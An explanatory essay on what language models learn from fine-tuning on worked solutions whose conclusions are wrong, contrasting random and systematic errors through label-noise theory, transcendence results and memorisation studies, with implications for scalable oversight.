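# What a model learns from demonstrations whose conclusions are wrong

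## Training on worked solutions, and the two kinds of mistake in them

Developers often teach a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to solve problems by training it to imitate worked solutions. Some of those solutions reach wrong answers. A model that imitates them may learn the problem-solving skill, the mistakes, or some of both. Which of these it learns matters most on hard tasks, where nobody can remove the wrong solutions before training.

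### How a model learns from a worked solution

A language model works on tokens, which *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes as chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

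Sampling means picking the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" would come next in about 15 runs out of 100. Greedy decoding means always taking the likeliest token, here "all", so the same opening always leads to the same text. The program divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities, and lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Because greedy decoding picks one token at a time, it may not produce the likeliest text overall. Jurafsky and Martin note that chatbots rarely use it because the results are generic and repetitive. It is common in experiments on reasoning, though, and Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use it to score all their models in *Shape of Thought*.

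A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. To teach a model to produce one, developers collect demonstrations. A demonstration is a problem together with a worked solution for the model to reproduce. The written reasoning in it is the trace, and the final answer that the trace arrives at is the conclusion. Whoever supplies or approves the demonstrations is the overseer, which may be a person, another model or an automatic checker, and the model in training is the student. (Some authors also use "demonstration" for an example that a user pastes into a prompt. Such examples leave the model itself unchanged.)

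The training method is supervised fine-tuning. The student has already gone through pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues with the same exercise on a much smaller set of demonstrations. For one demonstration, the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

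Here x is the problem, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the worked solution, and p is the probability the student currently gives each token, given the problem and the preceding tokens. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the solution as reasoning followed by an answer, and the sum runs over both. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to lower the average loss over all the demonstrations.

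Nothing in the formula marks a step as true or false. Take a tutor who teaches long multiplication but never carries into the hundreds column. To work out 251 × 13, the tutor first multiplies 251 by 3. The tutor writes 3 in the units column, gets 15 in the tens column but writes the 5 and drops the 1, and then writes 6 in the hundreds column, which gives 653 instead of 753. The tutor does the remaining steps correctly, multiplying 251 by 10 and adding the resulting 2,510 to 653, but ends up with 3,163 instead of 3,263.

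Suppose each digit is one token, and at the start of that row the student gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 6 a probability of 0.02. If the tutor had written 7, this token would have added 0.05 to the loss (with natural logarithms). The tutor wrote 6, so it adds 3.9, and training pushes the student toward 6. This push is large because the student strongly favored the right digit. Later in the same trace, the student trains on the sum 653 + 2,510, since each prediction starts from the tutor's tokens and not from what the student would have written. The tutor does this addition correctly, although the row 653 is wrong.

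OpenAI makes the same point about pretraining in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), noting that no statement in the text comes with a "true/false" label and that the model sees only positive examples. Fine-tuning uses the same loss whether or not the solutions are right, although they are supposed to be. In the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin explain that it is called "supervised" because each question comes with a correct answer or a response to the instruction, but this is an assumption about the data.

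Training on worked solutions can also be used to teach errors on purpose. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) used the standard loss to fine-tune a small model on 2,220 learners' solutions to maths word problems, each with its last line or two cut off. The model had to continue the learner's reasoning, errors included, to the answer it implied. On 587 held-out cases, the researchers counted how often the model's answer matched the learner's and how often it matched the correct one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) includes a teaching exercise that puts people in the model's place. Participants read a demonstration suggesting that New York was once considered a US capital, and then answer "What is the capital of the USA?" The exercise scores New York as correct because it fits the demonstration.

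Developers can exclude an error from the training loss, but only if it has already been identified. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each token's term in the loss by 0 or 1. When a trace contains a wrong first attempt followed by a critique and a revision, the tokens of the wrong attempt get 0 and the rest get 1. The attempt stays in the student's context, so the student learns to criticise and revise it without learning to write it.

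### What a student could take from a wrong demonstration

The tutor's solution to 251 × 13 contains one bad step among several good ones. A student could learn different things from it, and each would lead to different behavior on problems outside the training set.

- **The wrong answer.** The student may simply memorise that 251 × 13 is 3,163. This does damage when the same problem comes back, or a near copy of it, and otherwise leaves no sign.
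- **A wrong rule.** The student may learn to drop carries into the hundreds column. It would then answer 362 × 12 with 4,244 instead of 4,344, though it had never seen the problem. Its errors would fall on problems with such a carry, and someone who knew the rule could write down the wrong answers in advance.
- **Sound intermediate steps.** Splitting 13 into 3 and 10, shifting a row to the left and adding the rows are all correct procedure. A student that was weak at multiplication would get better at problems where the bad carry never comes up, such as 312 × 13.
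- **Habits of working.** Some traces include checks ("250 × 13 is 3,250, so the answer should be close to that") or go back and redo a step. A student that picks this up would write longer traces on new problems and catch some of its own slips, possibly in subjects other than arithmetic.
- **The format.** The student may learn to lay out its work and put the answer where a grading program looks for it. Its score can then go up without any change in its arithmetic. A test for this is to regrade the old and new outputs by hand, or with a program that accepts an answer anywhere in the text.
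- **A disposition to give bad answers.** Wrong solutions might shift the student toward being wrong in general. In that case errors would turn up on multiplications that the tutor always gets right, and in answers to questions that have nothing to do with multiplication.

Several of these can happen at once, and a single accuracy figure mixes them. A student helped by the sound steps and hurt by the bad rule might score higher than before on a test with few carries and lower on a test with many. Chandra and colleagues and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) both report that training only on traces with wrong conclusions can still improve a model's accuracy, and this mixing of effects is one reason to be careful with that finding. What a model learns from correct demonstrations is also an open question. Yu and colleagues review some studies in which fine-tuning seems mainly to teach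 the surface form of reasoning, and others in which students combine simple skills from training to solve harder, unseen problems.

Checking a trace's conclusion is a poor way to judge its steps. A wrong-answer trace is one whose conclusion fails a check against the reference answer, however sound its steps may be. The solution to 251 × 13 is a wrong-answer trace, although most of its steps are right. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes how small mistakes can grow along the chain until the answer is wrong, so early errors do tend to do more damage. Chandra and colleagues also found that a correct conclusion is not always a sign of sound reasoning.

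### Random and systematic mistakes

Another tutor knows the whole method, including carries, but is careless and makes random mistakes, such as miscopying a digit or writing 7 × 8 = 54. If the careless tutor and the no-carry tutor solve the same 1,000 problems, 100 of which need a carry into the hundreds column, each will get about 100 wrong.

| Problems | Careless tutor gets wrong | No-carry tutor gets wrong |
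|---|---|---|
| 100 with a carry into the hundreds | about 10 | 100 |
| 900 without one | about 90 | 0 |

Both tutors have a noise rate, meaning the share of conclusions that are wrong, of 10%, but their mistakes are distributed differently. A random mistake is one that nobody could predict from the problem, so repeated attempts would usually go differently. A systematic mistake is predictable from the problem and recurs whenever the same feature appears. If both tutors are asked for 251 × 13 ten times, the careless tutor will answer 3,263 about nine times, and the no-carry tutor will answer 3,163 every time.

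*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human overseer as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. For 251 × 13, the careless tutor's H assigns probability 0.9 to 3,263 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over other numbers, while the no-carry tutor's H assigns probability 1 to 3,163. For 312 × 13, where nothing carries into the hundreds, the no-carry tutor's H assigns probability 1 to the right answer, 4,056, and the careless tutor's H still assigns 0.1 to wrong answers.

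Measurement science has long made this distinction. The international vocabulary of metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines random error as the component that "varies in an unpredictable manner" across repeated measurements, and treats it as the total error minus the systematic part. One can average repeated measurements, usually on the assumption that the random part averages to zero. Averaging makes less sense for the conclusions of worked solutions, such as 3,263 and 54, so the frequency of each answer matters instead.

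Engineers sometimes distinguish the two kinds of mistake by cause instead. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) defines systematic errors as those with one shared cause, such as a term missing from a program's dictionary, so a single repair removes them all. Random errors have no single root cause, and the paper's examples include novel misspellings and extremely rare contexts. For most purposes this distinction agrees with the test of repetition. However, a program that misreads a rare phrase may well misread it the same way again, and by the test of repetition that mistake is systematic, though very narrow.

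Real overseers also mix the two kinds of mistake more than these tutors do. Someone might forget the carry half the time, so a reader could predict which problems might go wrong but not which of them would. Predictability also depends on the reader, since one who never thought to sort the problems by carries would take the no-carry tutor's 100 wrong answers for ordinary carelessness.

### When nobody can check the demonstrations

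None of this need cause much trouble for multiplication, because the conclusions can be checked with a calculator. Developers commonly run a similar automatic check on model-written traces and generally discard those that fail.

Problems arise when tasks are too hard for people to check. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot judge it efficiently. The agenda's reasons to expect systematic error from human judges in particular include limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested some simple procedures meant to help human judges. Their evaluators knew that the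 model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The procedures brought no overall advantage, although in one study, showing arguments for both answers helped in the cases where the model was wrong.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in a consistent direction. An example would be deciding what an experiment on a model's honesty implies about its behaviour elsewhere. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Asking more physicists in 1880 would not have exposed the error,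 because they would have given the same answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model trained on such flawed supervision will make mistakes on the same tasks, and that later human review is unlikely to catch them.

Approval can also give a pattern to mistakes that had none. Suppose a reviewer checks the careless tutor's work and can verify every step except carries into the hundreds. The reviewer removes the slips in all the other steps, so the only mistakes left are in problems with such a carry, even though the tutor still gets most of those problems right. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar but stronger effect when developers train a model for human approval, with the remaining errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

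So on hard tasks a set of approved demonstrations will probably contain some wrong ones, and no one will be able to tell which ones to discard or mask out of the loss. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a member of AISI's alignment team describes the default as training on tasks that have a verifier, using the model on tasks that don't, and hoping that it works out. The alternative is to train on the fallible demonstrations anyway. How well that can work depends largely on whether the demonstrators make mistakes more like those of the careless tutor or those of the tutor who never carries.

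## Why random mistakes can average out

A student that sees enough of the careless tutor's work can make fewer mistakes than the tutor. Correct solutions all reach the same answer, while careless slips scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer becomes the most common. The theory behind this started with a simpler task than multiplication, in which every label is yes or no.

### Learning from labels that are sometimes flipped

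In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and records what each one looks like and whether they were smuggling. Some records are wrong because the official misses a hidden stash or blames an honest traveller for contraband that someone else put in the bag. After training, the official adopts the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

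Their model of these errors is now called random classification noise. Each traveller's record is independently wrong with probability η, the noise rate, which is the same for every traveller, whatever they look like. Angluin and Laird require η to be below one half, because at one half the records contain no information about who is a smuggler, and above it they fit the opposite of the right rule better than the right rule.

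Let R be a rule's true risk, the share of travellers it gets wrong. Its noisy risk is the share of records it disagrees with. A disagreement can arise in two ways:

- The rule is wrong and the record is right, which happens with probability R(1 − η).
- The rule is right and the record is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − R)η.

If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two possible verdicts. Adding the two cases gives

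noisy risk = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

So noise adds the same amount, η, to every rule's score and multiplies the differences between rules by 1 − 2η. When η is below one half, that factor is positive, so the rule with the lowest true risk also has the lowest noisy risk, and the official can pick it without knowing which records are wrong. For example, if η = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the records, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 34%, and a rule no better than guessing disagrees with 50%.

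Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that this ordering holds even if none of the available rules is perfect. If one rule is perfect, its noisy risk equals the noise rate η, so the official can estimate η from the records alone. Angluin and Laird do this by guessing that η is at most 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, collecting more records each time, until the best rule's disagreement rate falls safely below the guess.

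### The cost in examples

The formula describes averages over an unlimited supply of records. With a limited number, a bad rule can get ahead of a good one by luck, and this happens more easily when noise has narrowed the gap between them. Suppose the official is choosing among N rules, one of them perfect, and wants the chosen rule to have a true risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Then this many records are enough:

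m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

The factor 1 − 2η is squared because the random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so when noise halves the gap, the official needs four times as many records. The table gives the number of records needed for 1,000 candidate rules, a true risk below 10% and 95% confidence.

| Noise rate η | Gap between a perfect rule and one that is wrong 10% of the time | Cost multiplier, 1/(1 − 2η)² | Records that suffice |
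|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 points | 1.6 | about 3,300 |
| 0.3 | 4 points | 6.25 | about 13,200 |
| 0.45 | 1 point | 100 | about 212,000 |

The figures in the last column are higher than necessary, since Laird also found a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The multiplier is harder to avoid. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a lower bound that contains the same 1/(1 − 2η)² and applies even to learners that use quantum computers. A noise rate of 10%, like the careless tutor's, therefore increases the number of examples needed only modestly, while a rate close to one half can increase it so much that learning becomes impractical, though still possible in principle.

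### More than two possible answers

Random mistakes do less harm when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose there are K possible labels, and with probability η the noise changes the right label to one of the K − 1 others, each equally likely. The right label then appears with probability 1 − η and each wrong one with probability η/(K − 1). The modal answer, meaning the one that the training data make most likely for a given problem, is still the right one as long as

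1 − η > η/(K − 1), which is the same as η < (K − 1)/K

For two labels the limit is one half, as before. It is 0.9 for ten labels and 0.999 for a thousand, so the right answer can be in a small minority and still be the commonest. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same limit for the risk. If the loss simply counts errors, their result says that

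noisy risk = η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))R

and K = 2 gives back the formula for the customs official. Their proof needs a loss whose values over all K labels add up to a constant. Counting errors meets this condition but the loss used to train language models does not, so the argument for text has to take another route.

Some papers instead define the noise level as the probability ρ that a label is redrawn uniformly from all K classes, which sometimes restores the right label. The right label then has probability 1 − ρ + ρ/K and each wrong one has ρ/K, so the right label leads by 1 − ρ, which is positive for any ρ below 1. This is the same noise on a different scale, with η = ρ(K − 1)/K. For example, redrawing 95% of labels among ten classes makes 85.5% of all labels wrong. A reader comparing noise levels across papers has to check which scale each one uses.

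In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 89% of the labels were then wrong, compared with 90% if every label had been random. An image-recognition network trained on this data still read 91% of test digits correctly. In another experiment, the researchers skewed the noise toward particular wrong digits, and the results held up as long as the right label remained slightly more common than any wrong one. Random mistakes therefore don't have to be evenly spread to average out. This matters because people's mistakes are probably uneven too; for example, they probably write 54 for 7 × 8 more often than 31.

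The same experiments allow a rough check on how the number of examples needed grows as labels get noisier. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The right label's lead, 1 − ρ, fell from 1/11 to 1/51. If the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, it should rise by a factor of (51/11)², or 21.5. The match is close for a formula that was not derived for neural networks, but this is a single comparison on an easy dataset.

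### From labels to text

Unlike the customs official, who picks one rule, a language model assigns probabilities. The cross-entropy loss from the previous section is lowest on average when those probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the careless tutor answers 251 × 13 correctly nine times out of ten. If the student gives the correct answer, 3,263, a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.33, counting only whether the answer is right or wrong. If it gives 0.99, the average loss rises to 0.47, because each of the tutor's mistakes now adds a much larger loss. A fully trained student therefore reproduces the tutor's rate of random mistakes along with the method.

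The student's error rate then depends on decoding. A student that samples at the ordinary temperature of 1 gets 251 × 13 wrong one time in ten, as the tutor does. With greedy decoding, it always returns its most likely answer, 3,263. If the tutor's mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the student's error rate to about 1 in 800. Asking the student many times and keeping the most common answer would have much the same effect as greedy decoding.

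The argument is stronger for worked solutions because it applies to each step separately. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, the tutor has an independent 3% chance of making a mistake at each one, and any mistake makes the conclusion wrong. Only about 30% of the tutor's solutions then end correctly (0.97 to the power of 40). But when the earlier steps are right, the next step is right 97% of the time, so greedy decoding picks the right step all 40 times and reaches the right conclusion. The share of wrong conclusions can therefore be far above one half while the right step remains the most likely at every point. This assumes that nobody selected the traces by their conclusions and that the student learns the individual steps. Experiments with corrupted digits test the second assumption more directly.

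### Students that outperform everyone they imitate

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model trained purely by imitation can do better than all of its overseers, whom they call experts. For each training input, one of k experts, picked at random, supplies the output. A reward measures how good each output is. Transcendence means that the model's average reward is higher than the best expert's.

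With unlimited data, the student learns the average of the experts' probability distributions. The paper's first proposition is that a student sampling from this average can't have a higher expected reward than the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Any improvement in this setup has to come from lowering the sampling temperature.

Proposition 3 deals with a single noisy expert who gives a best output with probability 1 − ρ and picks at random from all possible outputs with probability ρ. This is the redraw model again, so a best output is the most likely one for any ρ below 1. Greedy decoding always finds it, so the student beats the expert. Sampling at any sufficiently low temperature also beats the expert. The proof doesn't require the expert to be right most of the time. When ρ is close to 1, a best output is only slightly more likely than the others, which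 doesn't matter with unlimited data but would in practice.

Another proposition covers several experts who are each perfect in one area and guess everywhere else. With ten experts, nine are guessing on any given problem. Their guesses are spread evenly across the possible answers, so the correct answer is still the most common, provided that the test problems come from at least two areas.

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on human chess games from the website Lichess. The first model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players rated up to 1300 and the third's from players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the games as plain text, one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish,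 100 at each of three strengths, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy decoding, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. In positions from 100 of the 1000 model's games, near-greedy play raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% under ordinary sampling to 40.0%. Most of that gain came from a small number of positions with much larger improvements, the sort of positions where one would expect careless errors. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

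The 1500 model did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too uniform, and they show that players' moves in common positions vary less as the rating limit rises. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Three models are too few to confirm this, but it would make sense if beginners mostly make different mistakes from one another while stronger players share the same misunderstandings, which averaging could not remove. Zhang and colleagues say that their result concerns the removal of errors and gives no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

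### Mistakes that are random only in a crowd

A chess player who always misplays a certain endgame is making a systematic mistake, unlike the single noisy expert of Proposition 3. But if other players misplay that endgame in different ways, a model trained on all their games may still learn the right move. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this condition as uncorrelated errors, meaning that one expert's mistake on a question should not make another expert more likely to make the same mistake.

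They tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, which could not have been in the original training data of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each simulated expert had fixed beliefs and repeated any false ones whenever the topic came up. In one setting, an expert had only a 20% chance of holding the correct version of each fact. Otherwise it held a corrupted version, with one name swapped for another of the same type. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10 million paragraphs written by these experts. With 100 experts and greedy decoding, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

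The threshold for K classes explains how a 20% success rate can be enough. If 20 out of 100 experts pick the right answer from a hundred plausible ones, it has a large lead. With only five plausible answers, it would have no lead, because a fifth of the experts would pick it by chance. The number of experts also matters. A handful can easily produce a tie or a majority for a wrong answer, and more paragraphs from the same few people wouldn't fix that.

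Abreu and colleagues concede that non-experts often share misconceptions, so real errors are usually correlated. They propose that a model can still do well if people write more about subjects they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but was more likely to write about those, and with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate. This shows that it can help when people write less about what they don't know. It is weaker evidence about shared misconceptions, because the experts' false beliefs still seem to have come from random swaps.

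### What the careless tutor's student can learn

Most of these results assume that the student sees every problem or has unlimited data. The careless tutor's student has limited data and doesn't see every problem. It may see 251 × 13 only once, with one solution, and if the tutor made a mistake there, it has no other solution to compare. The mistakes therefore have to average out across different problems that share steps.

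Multiplication problems repeat many of the same steps. In 1,000 problems that each multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one, the product of 7 and 8 comes up about 130 times. If a tutor gets 10% of solutions wrong, and each solution takes about 15 operations, the tutor makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of the operations. So the student sees 56 about 129 times and something else perhaps once. If the student learns multiplication as a set of reusable steps, greedy decoding should give correct solutions even to problems the tutor got wrong. If it learns to map whole problems to whole answers, it has no repeated steps over which the mistakes can average out.

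The chess models had a similar problem. After about the 15th move, nearly every game reaches a position that appears nowhere else in the data, so a model can't simply count which move players preferred. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model groups similar positions together, and they support this with a map of its internal representations. The map is suggestive, but the model's playing strength is better evidence that it pools similar positions in some way.

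### When the student memorises the slips

Training often goes through the same data many times, and a student can then lower its loss further by memorising individual mistakes. If the one demonstration for 251 × 13 ends in 3,273 and the student has memorised it, greedy decoding will return 3,273. Large networks have more than enough capacity to do this. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that deep networks can fit pure noise without much longer training, as Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) recount in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*.

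Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They trained image classifiers on real and random data from 100 different starting points. After one pass through the real data, the networks consistently got some images right and others wrong, which suggests that the easy images shared a pattern. With random data, the differences between examples were much smaller. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), patterns come first because correct examples of the same class push the weights in a consistent direction early in training, while the pushes from wrong labels conflict and largely cancel. One remedy would be to stop training before memorisation sets in. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can hinder the memorising of noise without harming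 performance on real data.

Small language models show a similar sequence. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with a random wrong sum. One item gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. They scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000 the model was giving the right digit on nearly all the corrupted items, although it had been trained only on the wrong digit for those items. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong sums. By the end it reproduced them almost perfectly but was still almost perfect on new additions, so memorisation had done little damage beyond the corrupted items. At an intermediate layer, the researchers could still read off the right digit for about half of these items, but one layer later the memorised digit had replaced it. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar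 results, though Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as noise increases.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much higher noise, with less reassuring results. They trained two-layer networks, not language models, on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In the hardest setting, 80% of the training answers were wrong. In theory this should be manageable, because with 113 possible answers the right one remains the most common up to a noise rate of 99%. Yet after 200,000 passes through the data, the networks had memorised so much noise that it overwhelmed the correct rule on new problems. The networks still contained the rule, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect. This is encouraging about what networks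 can learn from noisy data, but the filter requires knowing the mathematical form of the solution, which nobody knows for an ordinary reasoning task.

Their networks also fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones at the very start of training, when usually the reverse happens. Liu and Lu attribute this to updating the weights on the entire training set at once, which can make each wrong label affect the weights more than each right one. They saw the same thing with handwritten digits. Language models normally train on small batches, and Du and colleagues' model did learn the right answers first. Still, early stopping is a less dependable safeguard than the older image experiments suggested.

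### When the noise depends on the problem

More data and fewer passes can help with all of these difficulties, but not if the mistakes are predictable. The derivation for the customs official used a single error rate η for every traveller, and Angluin and Laird show with a small example what can happen when the rate varies. Suppose there are two kinds of traveller, both smugglers. The first kind makes up 10% of the traffic, and the official records them wrongly 60% of the time. The second kind makes up the other 90%, and the official records them wrongly 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the records are wrong, which is still under half. The right rule, to stop everyone, disagrees with 49.2% of the records, but a rule that lets the first kind through disagrees with only 47.2%. The official will therefore adopt the wrong rule, and collecting more records will only make that more certain.

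## Why systematic mistakes are learned as part of the task

The customs official adopted a wrong rule because most of the records for one kind of traveller were wrong. The no-carry tutor is more consistent. It gives a wrong solution to every problem with a carry into the hundreds column, so a student that imitates it perfectly gets all of those problems wrong.

### Why the wrong rule has the lowest loss

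Suppose the overseer follows a wrong rule g on one region of problems and the correct rule f everywhere else. In that region, every demonstration of a problem x ends in g(x). If the student gives g(x) a probability of q, its loss on that conclusion is −log q, which falls to zero as q approaches 1. The correct answer f(x) affects the loss only because any probability the student gives it is unavailable for g(x). For 251 × 13, the tutor's answer is 3,163 and the correct answer is 3,263. A student that gives the tutor's answer a probability of 0.1 and the correct answer 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, while a student that has fully adopted the tutor's rule has a loss of zero.

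More demonstrations make this worse. A student might treat two or three dropped carries as slips, but after several hundred the pattern is unmistakable.

The table compares ideal students of the two tutors. Each student has unlimited data, learns the individual steps and uses greedy decoding.

| | Careless tutor | No-carry tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Student's error rate on all problems | 0% | 10% |
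| Student's error rate on problems with a carry into the hundreds | 0% | 100% |
| Student's error rate on the rest | 0% | 0% |

Taking a majority vote over a hundred answers from the no-carry tutor's student doesn't correct the error, because the student answers 3,163 every time. Grading each student against its own tutor's answers doesn't reveal the error either. The no-carry tutor's student would score 100%, while the careless tutor's student, which makes no mistakes, would score only 90%.

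### What the chance of a mistake depends on

Many cases fall between these two tutors, and learning theorists sort them by what the chance of a wrong label can depend on.

| Noise model | The chance of a mistake depends on | Can a learner recover the right rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | Yes, if the right label is the most common |
| Class-conditional | The right label | Yes, if the right label is the most common; otherwise only with knowledge of the noise |
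| Instance-dependent | The whole problem | Not from the data alone |
| Massart | The whole problem, but it always stays below one half | Yes, if the learner can represent the rule and has enough data |
| Malicious | Anything, including the learner's current state | Only roughly, with an error about as large as the noise rate |

**Class-conditional noise.** Suppose a clerk sorting photographs of wolves and dogs labels 30% of the wolves "dog" and 5% of the dogs "wolf". A table of such probabilities, called the transition matrix, fully describes the clerk's labeling. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) defines its entry Tᵢⱼ as the probability that an item whose right label is i receives the label j. With K labels, the matrix has K² entries. This clerk still labels most photographs of each animal correctly, so a student that picks the most common label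 for each kind of photograph will sort them correctly.

If the clerk labels 60% of the wolves "dog" and 10% of the dogs "wolf", the student will call every animal a dog. Someone who knew the matrix could still recover the right rule, because the clerk gives the label "dog" to 90% of the dogs but only 60% of the wolves. Estimating the matrix from noisy labels requires a further assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that each label appears more often on its own class than on any other. This clerk meets that assumption, since "wolf" goes to 40% of the wolves and only 10% of the dogs.

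**Instance-dependent noise.** No such matrix fits the no-carry tutor, because whether the tutor makes a mistake depends on the problem, not just on the right answer. Both 312 × 13 and 338 × 12 equal 4,056. The tutor gets the first one right, but in the second, adding 676 and 3,380 produces a carry into the hundreds, which the tutor drops to get 3,956.

The matrix therefore becomes T(x), with a separate set of probabilities for every problem x. The chance of seeing label j on problem x is then

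P(label j | x) = Σᵢ P(right label is i | x) · Tᵢⱼ(x)

The data give only the left side, and both factors on the right are unknown. Suppose the official's records describe 30% of a certain kind of traveller as smugglers. Perhaps 30% are smugglers and the official makes no mistakes. Perhaps all are honest and the official wrongly accuses 30%. Or perhaps all are smugglers and the official misses 70%. Each record has the same probability under all three accounts, so more records would not help to choose among them.

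The tutor's student faces the same ambiguity. The tutor might be doing ordinary multiplication badly, or correctly demonstrating a similar operation that has no carry into the hundreds. Both explanations fit every demonstration, so any reason to favour the first has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculator, a different tutor or what the student learned in pretraining.

Researchers who work on instance-dependent noise accept this limit and add assumptions. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, call T(x) unidentifiable and assume that similar items have similar matrices. This assumption seems reasonable for blurry photographs, but it would not reveal the no-carry tutor's mistakes, which are perfectly consistent across similar problems. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural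 Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions in use, including a cap on the noise rate and extra information about the matrix.

**Massart noise.** The cap on the noise rate is the most useful of these assumptions. Under Massart noise, the chance η(x) of a wrong yes-or-no label can vary from item to item, but for every item it stays below some fixed limit that is less than one half. To see why this is enough, compare any rule h with the right rule f. Where they agree, they match the same records. Where they differ, h disagrees with the record with probability 1 − η(x) and f with probability η(x). So

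noisy risk of h − noisy risk of f = average of (1 − 2η(x)) over all x, counting zero wherever h(x) = f(x)

If η(x) is always below one half, every mistake that h makes raises its noisy risk, so f has the lowest noisy risk. The official's records did not meet this condition. Letting the first kind of traveller through changed the noisy risk by 10% × (1 − 2 × 0.6) = −2 percentage points, from 49.2% to 47.2%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves the related result that a method that finds, in the limit, the best classifier for the noisy data also finds the best one for clean data.

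This guarantee is weaker than the one for uniform noise when the student can't represent the right rule. Suppose the student has to choose between two imperfect rules. The first is wrong on 10% of problems, all of them problems where the overseer slips 45% of the time. On those problems it disagrees with the overseer 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the right rule, so its overall disagreement is 1 percentage point higher (10% × 0.1). The second is wrong on only 5% of problems, but the overseer never slips on those, so its overall disagreement is 5 points higher. Training therefore favours the first rule, even though it is wrong twice as often. This reversal could not happen under uniform noise.

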